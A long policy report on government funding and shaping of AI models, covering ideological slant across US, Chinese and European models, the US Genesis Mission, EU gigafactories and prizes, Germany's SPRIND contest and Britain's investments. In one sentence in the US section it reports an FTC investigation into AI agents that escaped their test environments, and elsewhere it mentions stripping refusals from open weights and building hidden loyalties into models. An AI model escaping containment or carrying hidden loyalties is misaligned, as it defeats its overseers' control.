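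In the largest study of the question, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". This method is closer to ordinary use than asking a chatbot for its political opinions, and the answers depend less on the exact wording of the question.

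Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minorities more favourably than models from other regions did. The gap was widest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models gave much better ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

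Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok favoured those who stressed national sovereignty and central authority. Both companies are American and private, so neither nationality nor public funding can explain the difference. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

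One model in the study comes close to testing the claim about funding. Teuken is a small German model that a publicly funded consortium designed to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. When questioned in French and Spanish, it was a clear outlier at the progressive end. The funders' aim may have had an effect, but one small model is weak evidence, and nobody trained an otherwise identical model without that aim for comparison. The models from France's Mistral are just as European and did not stand out in the same way, so Teuken's answers are not obviously more European.

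*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also found, using a different method, that American and Chinese models reflect the values of their home countries. It scored the models' responses to debate statements on Hofstede's dimensions, a standard scale for comparing national cultures. Unlike Buyl and colleagues, it found that changing the language of the question generally made no significant difference. Both findings may be right, since the language of a question could affect how a model describes a particular politician without changing its broader attitudes.

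Locally developed models do not necessarily fit the local culture better. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), human judges rated answers to questions about customs and norms in six countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched or beat the national models on cultural fit. In Norwegian it scored a perfect 5.0, while a Nordic adaptation of a small Meta model scored 1.8. GPT-4o is a much larger model, so this was not a fair test of national development, but users face the same unequal choice. The judges were rating knowledge of local norms, which a model can have without sharing local political views.

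### State influence without state funding

The clearest examples of a state's values in a model come from companies that did not need the state's money. DeepSeek, for example, financed its early models with money from its founder's hedge fund. When the US standards agency, NIST, tested three of the company's models in 2025, they echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). One of them, V3.1, did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The testers ran the weights on their own machines, so the slant came from the model, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

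The agency belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The test looked only for Chinese narratives, so it did not measure whether American models repeat American ones. NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which used more questions, found that a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

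Pan and Xu tried to find out whether Chinese regulation explains this pattern. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

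The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. Chinese training text cannot fully explain it either, because the Chinese models also refused far more often than the others when asked in English. The tested version of ChatGLM, released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused 10% of the time, while the three later Chinese models refused 32–60%. This is the most suggestive evidence that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may have made it more open, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

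Waight and colleagues have the best causal evidence, because they changed the training text themselves. They further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text, on different sets of Chinese documents. Almost 80% of the time, a copy trained on 6,400 state-scripted news articles answered a question in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered no and described a "people's democracy". A few thousand articles would presumably have less influence on a frontier model already trained on a great deal of Chinese text.

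They also compared answers from commercial models across 37 countries, each with a language spoken mostly within its borders. The models gave more favourable accounts of the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and Fortune (2026) notes that there is no sign that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models. A model's slant may not always serve the state that regulates its developer. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian, but repeated Kremlin talking points in several of its Russian answers. The most likely source of those talking points is Russian text on the web, though the audit had only seven questions.

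This suggests a cheaper option for a democratic government than building a model. Waight and colleagues point out that publishers of high-quality text are restricting access to it, while governments give their own messages away. A government could pay newspapers, archives and universities to open their collections to AI developers. It would have no say over the finished models, but its country's writing would reach people who will never use a national chatbot.

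### Whose values, and who can change them?

People in a democracy disagree about values. A charter that 97% of them accept settles few political arguments, because settling them would lose it much of that support. For example, the Swiss charter requires the model to distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking contested partisan positions, but the two sides of the abortion debate disagree about which of these a position on abortion is. A newly elected government might also want to rewrite the charter of a model that it pays for, and the model would then express that government's values.

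Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, says that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model's answers always emphasise some things over others. Companies promise it nonetheless, and Fortune reports that Anthropic gave Claude 94% on the company's own test of even-handedness. In an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), De Bie compares AI to journalism, where democracies protect a free press rather than try to make every newspaper neutral. On this view, a public model is useful as one model among several, and a single national project that absorbed its competitors would do harm even if its values were good.

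Users can also retrain open models. In Buyl's study, a model that the Saudi company SILMA AI built on Google's open-weight Gemma landed at the opposite end of the political map from Google's own Gemini. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards and remove its refusals. Yet the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance of opinion. Refusals may be easier to train away than a slant in how a model tells a story, because they are easier to spot. Embedded values are best understood as a default setting that most users will keep but a hostile government with a few engineers will change.

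A state could use the same method to embed either democratic values or propaganda in a model. The Apertus procedure would work with any charter, so a ministry could replace the two-page original and repeat the steps. Protection against this depends on how the model is governed. The Swiss team published its charter, data and code, which would make a partisan rewrite fairly easy to notice. A secret programme would lack this check, and its staff could even build in hidden loyalties to particular people.

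A model's values can influence people only if they use it, and people seem to choose models mainly on capability and price. DeepSeek's downloads rose by nearly 1,000% in 2025 after R1 matched much more expensive American models, which exposed more people to its political slant. The publicly funded models so far have been well behind the frontier. Unless that changes, a government could shape its model's answers exactly as it wanted and still have little influence on what most people read.

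### Chinese and American rules on AI content

Governments can also set rules for models that they did not fund. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, counts 611 AI services and 306 apps that had completed the compulsory registration by November 2025. The regulator can also influence how models are developed. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms had improved their blocking of sensitive content.

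In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directed agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

| | China's 2023 measures | US order of July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
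| What they must do | Uphold "core socialist values" and prevent banned political content | Give truthful answers and not deliberately build in ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them |
| How the state checks | Security assessment and registration before launch, for services that could influence public opinion | Terms in the purchase contract |
| Penalty | Fines or closure | Loss of the contract and the cost of decommissioning the system |

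The Chinese measures prescribe an ideology and apply to what the public can read. The American order applies only to the government's own purchases, so a company that refuses to comply can keep selling the same model to everyone else. Companies can also show compliance by disclosing their system prompts and guidelines, which is close to the transparency that Buyl and colleagues recommend. But the order is not itself neutral, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to keep out of models. Officials also have to decide what counts as neutral, and Buyl and colleagues warn that this makes such rules open to political abuse.

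The order's wider effect depends on how companies respond. A company that wants federal contracts could make a separate version of its model for the government or change the model for all its customers. The answers the public gets would change only if it did the latter.

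## What has the US government funded so far?

The United States has no AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, two years after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for one. Its largest public AI effort, the Genesis Mission, pays scientists to use AI in their research. Federal agencies also give academics computing time and sign contracts with the leading AI companies. The White House relies largely on voluntary promises in its dealings with these companies.

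### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials also compared the mission to Apollo (McKenzie, 2025). It is run by the Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project and now has 17 national laboratories.

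The order requires the department to build a single platform, mostly from existing resources such as supercomputers, decades of experimental data and automated laboratories. Researchers would use it to train scientific foundation models, which are large models that learn from data such as protein structures and can be adapted to particular problems. AI agents would test hypotheses in simulations and help run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges and 270 days (until late August 2026) to show the platform working on one of them.

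The mission's best-known goal is to make American science and engineering twice as productive, with twice the impact, in ten years. The department set this goal, which does not appear in the order. Meeting it would take growth of about 7% a year, but there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity. The order calls for annual reports on publications, prototypes and other advances, but AI makes papers easier to write, so the number of publications could double without any increase in discoveries.

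The Department of Energy chose its first 278 projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added 12 large projects, worth $159 million together, and six small ones, for a first-year total of 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In one of the October projects, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital copy of its experimental fusion device to work out how best to run the real one. In another, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures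 to five times its size, so that models can learn from it how to engineer crops and microbes.

Small projects get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large ones normally get $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, a team that spent all $15 million on chips would get 7.5 million chip-hours, slightly more than the Swiss used to train Apertus and about 3% of what xAI used for Grok 4. The small projects chosen in July will not finish before spring 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

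### How much of the money is new?

*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) put the whole mission at $5 billion, with several federal agencies contributing. The order provided no money. The mission can only use what Congress appropriates, so unless Congress increases the science budget, new Genesis projects have to compete with other research for funding.

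The first $320 million came in December 2025, and insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reported that it would be used to start building the platform. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, says that the department "recolored" this funding as Genesis money. Lockwood's partial breakdown supports that description, because it includes $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that dates from 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment that has been running since the 1980s. It also includes $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data, and $30 million for a consortium that develops scientific models.

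A more serious complaint is that the department has taken money from other research to pay for Genesis. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and the mission's director, rejected reports of this in an interview for Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Diverting a grant leaves some scientists without money, whereas a relabelled grant still goes to the same scientists. Lockwood's figures are good evidence of relabelling in the first package, but they cannot show whether Gil is right about diversion. Settling that would require comparing what each field received before and after Genesis began, allowing for any cuts Congress would have made anyway.

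The department offered $293 million in its main call for proposals, but the projects it chose would cost at least $361 million. The July nuclear project and the 12 large October projects come to $219 million, and the other 284 would add at least $142 million even if each received the minimum for a small project. The department must have found more money or be counting on future budgets. It warns that choosing a project does not commit it to funding the work.

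Companies have promised far more than that. In July the Department of Energy (2026) reported over $800 million in commitments from its partners, including computing, access to models and some direct funding. In October the White House announced that 11 partners would provide $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, with Anthropic and Google also contributing. These figures probably overstate what the companies are giving up, because credits usually cost less to provide than their list price. The companies may also gain customers, since scientists who build their work around one company's tools will find it hard to switch.

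### Who supplies the models?

Most of the general-purpose AI in Genesis comes from companies. Project teams get access to industry partners' models and software, and time on the laboratories' supercomputers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses Meta's models, according to Meta. OpenAI's information-sharing agreement with the department leaves specific projects to later contracts. Axios reported in *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) that the start-up Reflection AI would supply the national laboratories with open-weight models.

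In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) also launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science, starting with Genesis-Science-1. The department's partner is Arcee, a small American company that trains open models. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the computing power and will train the model, while government scientists choose the problems, supply data and test the results. The model will have around a trillion parameters, and Arcee has promised to release the weights by the end of 2026.

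Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes a plan to train the model in "workbenches", which contain the code, data, tools and failed attempts from a research task. Scientists often inherit old code, half-finished simulations and contradictory records, and the workbenches will reproduce such situations. The model has to plan the work, run approved tools in an isolated environment, recover when something breaks and write a report that another researcher can check. Experts then judge whether the conclusion is sound. People will still approve decisions about safety, publication and the use of resources, and the model will not have general access to the department's systems.

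Argonne wants open weights because a laboratory may need to keep the same version of a model for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it on its own machines. The insurance argument for sovereign AI applies here on a smaller scale, since even an American supplier can change or withdraw a model during an experiment.

### Who decides, and who owns the results?

The energy secretary sets the mission's priorities, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. Gil directs the work. The companies take part through a consortium. In July it had 41 members from industry, non-profits and philanthropy, alongside the national laboratories and five nuclear-security sites. The order does not give these members a vote on what the government funds.

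Their influence is less formal. Large teams had to include a company to apply, and 157 companies are taking part in the first 278 projects, compared with 142 universities. The department also had trouble finding independent reviewers. Lockwood noticed an unusual open call for them and suspects that most of the usual reviewers had a conflict of interest because they were applying themselves.

The order left the energy secretary to write the ownership rules, including those for inventions that come out of AI-directed experiments. American law already lets universities and small companies keep most patents on inventions they make with federal grants, while the government gets a free licence to use them. A company that lends a model to Genesis has no reason to give up ownership of it. Anyone will be able to download the finished weights of Genesis-Science-1, but organisations that contribute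 data still own that data and set the terms for its use.

Companies may benefit most from access to federal laboratories' scientific data and hard, unsolved problems, which the patent rules do not cover. Both are valuable for training, and a developer cannot get them from the web. The order requires data-use agreements and security checks for outside partners. The details of those agreements will determine whether a company may use what it learns from a Genesis project to improve its commercial models.

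### Is Genesis a frontier AI programme?

Genesis is mainly a programme for applying AI to science. Many of its projects use existing models, and others build specialised ones, for instance to design enzymes. It also has offshoots that are not about AI models, such as Quantum Genesis, a quantum computing effort that FedScoop counts among the mission's "side quests".

Genesis-Science-1 comes closest to being an exception, since it will be a large language model that can write code and use tools. But its size doesn't guarantee frontier performance. Arcee's previous large model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of what Apertus took. Genesis-Science-1 will presumably need several times more than Trinity Large, but even ten times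 as much would be less than was used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It could still be very useful to a laboratory, because few other models will have been trained on so much real laboratory work.

The hardware could eventually matter more than the model. A Department of Energy (2026) timeline includes Solstice, a supercomputer that the department is building with Oracle and Nvidia. It is due to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip does the work of two and a half H100s, Solstice could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about six weeks. A department fact sheet lists a method for training models of up to a trillion parameters among the platform's features, and says that the system has to work in classified settings.

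With such a machine, the US government could attempt a large training run of its own, which it could not have done in 2024. It would still lack the researchers and the billions of dollars' worth of experiments that come before a competitive run, and scientists promised time on the machine would object. Genesis gives the government part of what it would need for a frontier programme, without committing it to one.

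### Academic computing, defence contracts and shares

The National AI Research Resource has the more modest aim of giving academics some of the computing power that companies have. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $430 million a year, which is roughly what Anthropic spent on computing in 2023. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with much less. The pilot relied on existing public machines and on donations, including $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in computing from Microsoft. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, for up to $35 million over five years. Researchers can use the resource to study or adapt models, but not to train a frontier model.

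The Pentagon pays frontier developers more directly. In the summer of 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop AI for national security. Most of the money goes to adapting models that the companies would have built anyway. The Pentagon also gets less control than a large customer might expect, as its dispute with Anthropic showed.

There is no public sign that the federal government owns shares in a frontier AI developer, although it has bought stakes in other companies it considers strategic. In the best-known case, in August 2025, it converted $8.9 billion it had already promised the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake in an AI company on those terms would give taxpayers part of any profit, but it would not let officials decide which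 models the company trains or how it releases them.

The table's last column shows how long Anthropic would take to spend each sum on computing at its third-quarter 2026 rate of about $109 million a day. The Genesis figures overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

| Programme | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's computing costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis, first awards, December 2025 | $320 million | 3 days |
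| Genesis, main call for proposals, 2026 | $293 million | 3 days |
| Genesis, all agencies | $5 billion | 46 days |
| Genesis, company pledges, October 2026 | $2.4 billion in tools and credits | 22 days |
| National AI Research Resource, as proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | 24 days |
| Pentagon contracts with four developers, 2025 | Up to $800 million | 7 days |

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

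On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI, and that Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. For now, the term could include software as simple as a spam filter. The Energy Department's October announcement uses it for Genesis projects, but this does not mean that they involve superintelligence in the usual sense.

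The order followed a White House lunch where Trump and nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders discussed AI risks (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 2026). Company leaders also signed a one-page safety accord, which *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes as separate from the order. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Their refusal matters because they own many of the data centres that other developers use.

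The accord has no penalties and no timetable, so a company that broke it would risk little more than the president's displeasure, though that is still a real risk for firms that need federal contracts and export licences. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. A June order took a similar approach. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), it expanded federal oversight of advanced models but asked developers for only a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

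In early October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office

They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, infrastructure operators, religious organisations and public interest groups. Stan notes that the force has no budget and no authority in law. It therefore cannot fund a model or order a company to do anything. Neither Gil nor Kratsios is among its leaders.

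The four do have considerable power in their own jobs. Michael's office works with AI companies on defence technology, and Clayton oversees the agencies that could warn those companies about foreign spies. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from their test environments, so both companies have to cooperate with an official who may later take them to court.

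## How do the European Union, Germany and Britain spend their money?

European governments spread their money over shared data centres, prizes, research grants, shares in start-ups and government contracts, rather than funding a single platform like the Genesis Mission's. In return, the public gets anything from computing time to a model that anyone can download. Only a European Union prize and a contest run by SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, aim directly to produce frontier models or the companies that could build them.

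### The AI gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a very large data centre for training and running AI models, which companies build with public help. Ursula von der Leyen announced the EU's plan for gigafactories in February 2025. A later informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026. It involves up to €10 billion of public money and an expected €20 billion more from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information site.

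The call allows for at most seven gigafactories, with up to four projects in one lot and up to three larger ones in a second. Both "at least 7" and "up to seven" appear on the platform, but only the second is correct. There could be more than seven sites, since a gigafactory may be spread over several locations or countries.

The scheme works in five steps:

1. A consortium of companies, investors and public bodies applies. The deadline was 12 November 2026.
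2. The winners should be known around the start of 2027.
3. Each winner has 18 months from signing the contract to start operating. A smaller gigafactory must begin with at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory (a public AI computing centre) has today. A larger one may begin with up to twice as many.
4. The EU buys computing time, for up to €100 million at a smaller gigafactory and €200 million at a larger one. National governments match these sums.
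5. In a second phase, the smaller gigafactories grow to at least three times the size of today's best AI factory and the larger ones to at least four times. The EU pays up to €400 million or €800 million more, and governments match that too.

The consortium owns the data centre, while start-ups, researchers and public authorities use the computing time that the public sector has bought. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this public money as guaranteed demand. A bank will lend more readily to a data centre that already has a large customer. The arrangement also spares governments the risk of owning expensive chips that soon go out of date, but it leaves them owning none of the hardware when the contract ends.

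The maximum EU payments add up to €5 billion, and national matching doubles that to the advertised €10 billion. Only €1 billion of the EU money belongs to the first phase. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) gives about the same figure for what has been committed. Much of the rest will presumably have to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

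The Commission estimates that each gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future. Seven would cost €28–35 billion, which is consistent with the planned total of €30 billion. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion, slightly more than the planned total for all seven gigafactories.

Europe's most powerful AI factory is built around JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. It is among the world's ten most powerful systems, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A larger gigafactory would have at least 96,000 chips, four times as many as JUPITER. This is close to the original plan for five sites, each with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s, according to the think tank interface. With 96,000 H100s, a gigafactory could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about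 three and a half months if nobody else used it. Newer chips would be faster, but the first sites may not open until mid-2028, three years after Grok 4 came out.

Some critics doubt that Europe's main problem is a shortage of chips. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports that legislators and experts were unsure whether the plan was big enough or had the right purpose, and that some preferred goals for particular fields. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, agrees that Europe needs more compute but calls it "no magic pill". It found that site selection for the existing AI factories favoured geographic spread and existing supercomputing centres over established AI hubs. Few European developers could make good use of 100,000 chips at once. If the gigafactories mostly run finished models for businesses, they may still be worthwhile, but they will do little to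 bring Europe to the frontier.

The gigafactories will also depend on American hardware. Consortia may buy from Europe or "likeminded" countries, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Europe gets roughly 85% of its AI chips from Nvidia, according to The Next Web (2026). The gigafactories would help if a foreign company switched off its AI service, but not if the US government stopped exports of new chips.

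### A year of public computing time

In February 2026 the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a prize for a single project. The winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for a year and must train a model with at least 400 billion parameters, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, runs the supercomputer network. It has bought 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI factories, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

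CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) sets out the competition's conditions. A company had to lead each bid, and applicants had to be based in the EU and under EU control. They also needed experience developing models with more than 100 billion parameters, which very few European companies have. The winner must publish the model's weights and architecture.

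On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* (Petryszyn, 2026) names the German research organisation Fraunhofer as a partner. Domyn has built large models before, including one with 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Although it is under EU control, the company also works with non-European partners, and says it is building a supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates (Domyn, 2026).

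Domyn calls the prize one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever made. As a rough guess, the whole network can do as much AI work as 40,000 H100 chips, counting JUPITER in full and discounting the older machines. The prize would then equal the use of 1,000 H100s for a year, or 8.8 million chip-hours. That is about one and a half times the computing used for Apertus and 1/28 of what xAI used for Grok 4. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $18 million.

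At the efficiency of the Apertus run, this amounts to about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the model used all 400 billion parameters for every token, the developers could afford to train it on this much text:

9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 400 billion) ≈ 3.75 trillion tokens

That is about nine tokens per parameter, less than half the recommended 20. This is probably why the Commission asks for a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. With 40 billion active parameters, the same computing time would be enough to train on 37.5 trillion tokens. In practice the team will have less computing time for the final training run, because trial runs and failures also use up the allowance.

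The number of parameters is therefore a poor test of whether a model belongs at the frontier. Arcee's Trinity Large already has 400 billion parameters, yet it took far less compute to train than Apertus did. The Commission's other condition, that the model outperform the state of the art on a range of relevant tasks, is much harder to meet.

The record of France's Mistral shows how hard EUROPA's task would be. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the trillion-parameter model scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Downing calls Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, which is hard to reconcile with the 47 that Korea's Motif scored in August, unless the index changed in between. Either way, EUROPA would have to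 use a prize worth less than a tenth of the cost of one Grok 4 run to overtake an established developer.

An earlier EU competition had more modest aims. It offered small companies €250,000 each and 2 million chip-hours per project on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI (AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge*). Winners had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, and could either release it for non-commercial use or publish their findings (CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*). One result was TildeOpen, the model whose developers filtered out Russian propaganda. The new prize benefits the public more because the winner has to release the weights. But it also lasts only a year, and someone else will have to pay to keep the model up to date.

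### SPRIND's staged contest

SPRIND, which the German federal government owns, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge excludes copies of existing models, small efficiency gains and plans that rely mainly on more compute. According to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), applicants had to propose something that could be at least ten times better on one important measure, such as data or energy use.

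The contest was open to teams based in the EU, Britain, Israel or the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Switzerland. In July 2026 SPRIND announced ten winners of the first round: three from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* names eight of them: After Labs, Aionic Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Feyer, Ontic Labs, Paradigma, UMA and Weight Space Labs. The other two are still working in secret. The winners' projects include robots that learn a model of the physical world, systems that keep learning after training, and a model trained on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text.

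A jury will then decide which teams continue, using the milestones in SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026):

| Stage | Ends | Teams | Maximum per team | Total | What a team should show by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million | First evidence that the idea works |
| 2 | October 2027 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million | Whether it keeps working at larger scale |
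| 3 | July 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million | A working prototype that users are testing |

SPRIND takes no shares, and the teams own their results, but EU state aid rules require SPRIND to keep some rights, according to its *FAQ* (2026). It may use the results itself. For up to three years after the agreement ends, it can also require a team that fails to commercialise its results to license them to others on fair terms. This gives the public some protection against paying for an invention that nobody uses.

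The design avoids the main mistake of Japan's Fifth Generation project because it backs ten technical approaches at once. If each team independently has a 5% chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But the jury also has to keep the right team, and it drops at least four of the ten after seven months, which may be too soon for radical ideas to show results.

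Even a success would be small by frontier standards. SPRIND plans to help each of the three finalists raise up to €1 billion, but the money is not in its budget and would have to come from other investors, as The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* points out. SPRIND notes that three young European companies, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, have already raised very large sums. This makes the €1 billion target more believable, but it also suggests that the best-connected founders can raise money without SPRIND.

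The bet depends on a new method giving a lab a bigger advantage than a large stock of chips would. If a German team found such a method, the American companies would try to copy it and could run it on far more hardware, which is why SPRIND wants its teams to develop "technical secrets". Such secrets have tended not to last long in AI, so a European lab might have only months to turn a discovery into a lasting lead.

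### Two research institutes

RAISE, the Resource for Artificial Intelligence Science in Europe, is a "virtual institute" that brings together computing power, data and research money without a central laboratory. It helps scientists use AI in fields such as healthcare and disaster prediction. The Commission unveiled a €107 million pilot in November 2025. The plans include access to the gigafactories and €75 million for training AI talent, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025).

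RAISE funds researchers through Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Grant holders normally own what they produce, and their support ends with the grant, although the Commission wants to expand RAISE in the next budget. RAISE is more like a small Genesis Mission than a frontier AI programme. Its pilot budget is a third of the first Genesis package, and most of its users will need good scientific tools rather than the largest possible language model.

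The more ambitious European Frontier AI Initiative plans a non-profit laboratory that would rank among the world's best. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the initiative's first priorities as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI agents, AI for machines that act in the physical world, and models that predict how that world behaves. A non-profit laboratory could publish more than a company and would not have to please investors. It would still have to pay for chips and compete for researchers with companies that offer shares.

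### Britain as investor and customer

The British government buys shares in British start-ups through its £500 million Sovereign AI fund. The fund says it invests £1 million to £10 million at a time, on the same terms as a private investor. Founders can also get fast-track visas, access to national data sets, and grants and contracts of up to £10 million.

The most unusual part of the offer is up to a million free chip-hours on public supercomputers. That is a sixth of what it took to train Apertus, or about eight days on all of Isambard-AI. It is far too little to train a frontier model, but a company could use it to retrain a 70-billion-parameter open model on 100 billion tokens about 25 times. This suits companies with a narrow aim, such as Cosine with its coding model.

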